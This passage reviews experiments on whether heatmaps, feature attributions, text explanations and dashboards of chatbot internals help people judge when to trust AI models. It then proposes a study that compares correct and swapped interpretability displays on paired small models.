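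Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether heatmaps help people judge when to trust a model that recognises bird species in photographs. They divided 180 psychology students into nine groups. One group saw no explanations, five saw maps of the important regions of each image, and three saw explanations based on concepts, on contrasts or on changes that would have led to a different answer. Participants then predicted which images the model would classify correctly.

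The groups with maps did not do significantly better than the group without explanations. Explanations based on concepts, such as stripes, and on changes to the image did significantly better than the maps. The maps also did not help people tell a more reliable model from a less reliable one.

Despite the title, the study provides little evidence about attention weights. The image model has no attention heads like those in language models, and the maps came from gradients and similar techniques. The groups were also small, with about 20 people each if the researchers divided participants evenly, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The result is better evidence about heatmaps as a format, since it suggests people need to know what a region contributed as well as where it is.

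### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

A person relies on a model appropriately if they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. An explanation can make people more accurate overall without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is right on 70 of 100 questions, and people accept 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. They accept 56 right answers and 15 wrong ones. If a persuasive display raises both rates by ten percentage points, they accept seven more right answers and three more wrong ones. The display looks helpful, but people are no better at telling the two apart. On questions where the model is usually wrong, the same display would lead them to accept more additional wrong answers than right ones.

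Experiments therefore need to report the two rates separately. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations based on input features, a category that includes highlighted words, didn't improve people's decisions and led them to accept too many wrong predictions. Explanations based on similar examples reduced this overreliance, and people who had them did better than people working alone or the AI alone. This may be because an example gives people something to compare with the case in front of them, whereas a highlight mostly shows what the model used. Results from other studies vary, and Cau (2025) describes the evidence on whether feature-based explanations improve accuracy or reduce overreliance as inconclusive.

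Research on language models' text explanations mostly finds that they raise trust regardless of their quality. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) summarises several such results. How explanations are presented matters more than whether they are correct, and in one study even unfaithful explanations raised trust. Showing a model's reasoning made people more willing to take its advice when the reasoning was correct, but their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the answer, not on how good the reasoning was.

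Similarly, seven of the eight hotel-review participants accepted the described patterns that matched their own ideas about fake reviews and rejected the others. Qu and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, because people didn't follow the model blindly. This is better than blind acceptance, but it means explanations have the least effect when users most need them, which is when the model relies on something they would never have thought of.

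Warnings and explicit reasons to doubt an answer seem more promising than added detail. The message about the odd apartment worked because it drew people's attention to the apartment itself. An attribution interface could similarly flag answers when most of the influence comes from error nodes, or when the highlighted words are far from anything relevant to the question. No experiment has tested whether such warnings help people reject a language model's mistakes.

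### Showing people a chatbot's internal traits

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that a dashboard of a model's internals "might help users spot AI errors". Experiments with ordinary users have so far tested only simple versions. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) catalogues interfaces to model internals and lists only three for lay users. All three show summary readings of the model's internal state. One shows what the model has inferred about the user, and the other two show the chatbot's traits, such as empathy or toxicity.

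Karny and colleagues built both trait displays. To find the direction for a trait, they had a model write replies that express the trait and replies that express its opposite, averaged the internal states for each set, and subtracted one average from the other. The chatbot's score is how far its current state lies along that direction. The displays don't show which words or heads produced the score.

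In their first study, Karny and colleagues asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot and predict its traits. On average, people misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. They made these predictions before seeing the display, so the study can't show whether the display improves predictions. It did find that the display raised people's trust in the chatbot, even though the display measured hallucination, the tendency to make things up, poorly. The hallucination score accounted for only 34% of the variation in the level that the researchers' test instructions had asked for.

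The second study, from May 2026, is much closer to a proper test. Researchers randomly assigned 246 people to talk to a chatbot for ten minutes with no display, a fixed display calculated from the chatbot's instructions, or a display that updated after every message. People then rated the chatbot on six traits, and the researchers measured how far the ratings were from the model's average internal scores. Both displays reduced people's errors, and the updating one reduced them more. The differences were modest, about a third of a standard deviation. The displays also reduced people's overconfidence about predicting the chatbot, the opposite of what happened with GPT-4's written explanations.

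Karny and colleagues graded people's predictions against the same kind of score that the display had shown them, so someone who remembered the chart and copied it would do well even if the scores had nothing to do with the chatbot's replies. The researchers did check the scores, which closely tracked the level of each trait that test instructions asked for. In another check, however, messages written to make the chatbot sycophantic raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06, on a scale from −1 to 1, while messages written to make it empathetic raised its empathy score by 0.66. Either the messages didn't make the chatbot sycophantic or the score didn't reflect it. To tell whether a display helps people anticipate behaviour, the researchers would have to grade people's predictions against what the chatbot wrote.

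### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given people a display of attention heads and features and measured whether they predicted a language model better or caught more of its errors. Such an experiment would need a deliberately wrong display as well as a correct one. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether people had learned from the content or had just paid more attention because the screen looked scientific. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, in *Imperfections of XAI*, note that researchers have studied the effects of incorrect AI advice but neglected those of incorrect explanations.

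The wrong display has to look as convincing as the right one, which is difficult to achieve by hand. Training two small models to give the same answers for different reasons would solve this. For example, both might complete "Visitors to Paris love the Eiffel Tower, which is in" with "Paris", but model A retrieves the landmark's location while model B copies the last city mentioned. The display for A would show features for Parisian landmarks at "Tower", and the display for B would show a head copying "Paris" from earlier in the sentence. Swapping them would give each model a wrong display that is a real display of the other model.

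The participant then predicts the answer to an altered prompt, "Visitors from Rome love the Eiffel Tower, which is in". Model A still answers "Paris", and model B answers "Rome". Nothing in the original prompt or answer reveals which model the participant is dealing with, so only the display can help. Researchers would randomly assign people to four groups:

| Group | What people see besides the prompt and answer |
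|---|---|
| No display | Nothing |
| Words only | The prompt, coloured by each word's contribution |
| Correct display | Coloured words, heads and features from the model that answered |
| Swapped display | The same kind of screen, taken from the other model |

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers would have to confirm that the displays meant to be correct show heads and features that affect each model's answer. Switching off those heads and features should change the answer, and switching off random ones should not. The researchers would also need several pairs of models with different shortcuts, because with only one pair, participants would soon learn to look for a single copying head.

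The main outcome would be the share of altered prompts for which people correctly predict the model's answer. If half the questions come from each kind of model, people without a display should score about 50%. If the group with the correct display scores 65% and the group with the swapped display scores 35%, people are reading the heads and features and drawing the right conclusions from them, so a faithful display would be worth having. If both groups stay near 50% but are more confident than the group without a display, the display raises people's confidence without improving their predictions. If the group that sees only coloured words also scores 65%, adding the heads and features does not help people predict the model's answers.

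A second task could measure reliance. People would see the models' answers about landmarks they are unlikely to know and decide whether to accept each answer. Half the answers would be wrong. The researchers would report separately how often people accepted right and wrong answers, and how confident they were in each decision. Half of each group could write down their own answer first, to test whether this keeps them from being distracted, as it seemed to do with the apartments.

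Such an experiment would have to be larger than most studies of these tools. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, it would take about 90 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. Detecting a two-point gain, like the one from GPT-4's written explanations, would take about 560 in each. Participants would also need some training on the display and a short test of whether they can read it, because otherwise a poor result might only mean that the display was confusing.

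The models in this design are much simpler than ordinary language models. Each has a single planted reason for its answer, while an ordinary model's answer usually draws on several mechanisms at once, and part of any attribution graph consists of error nodes. If the displays fail on the simple models, that would suggest they will also fail on ordinary ones. If they succeed, it would be worth repeating the test on an ordinary model, using prompts like the indirect object sentences, where researchers already know that repeating "Mary" makes GPT-2 small more likely to answer "John".
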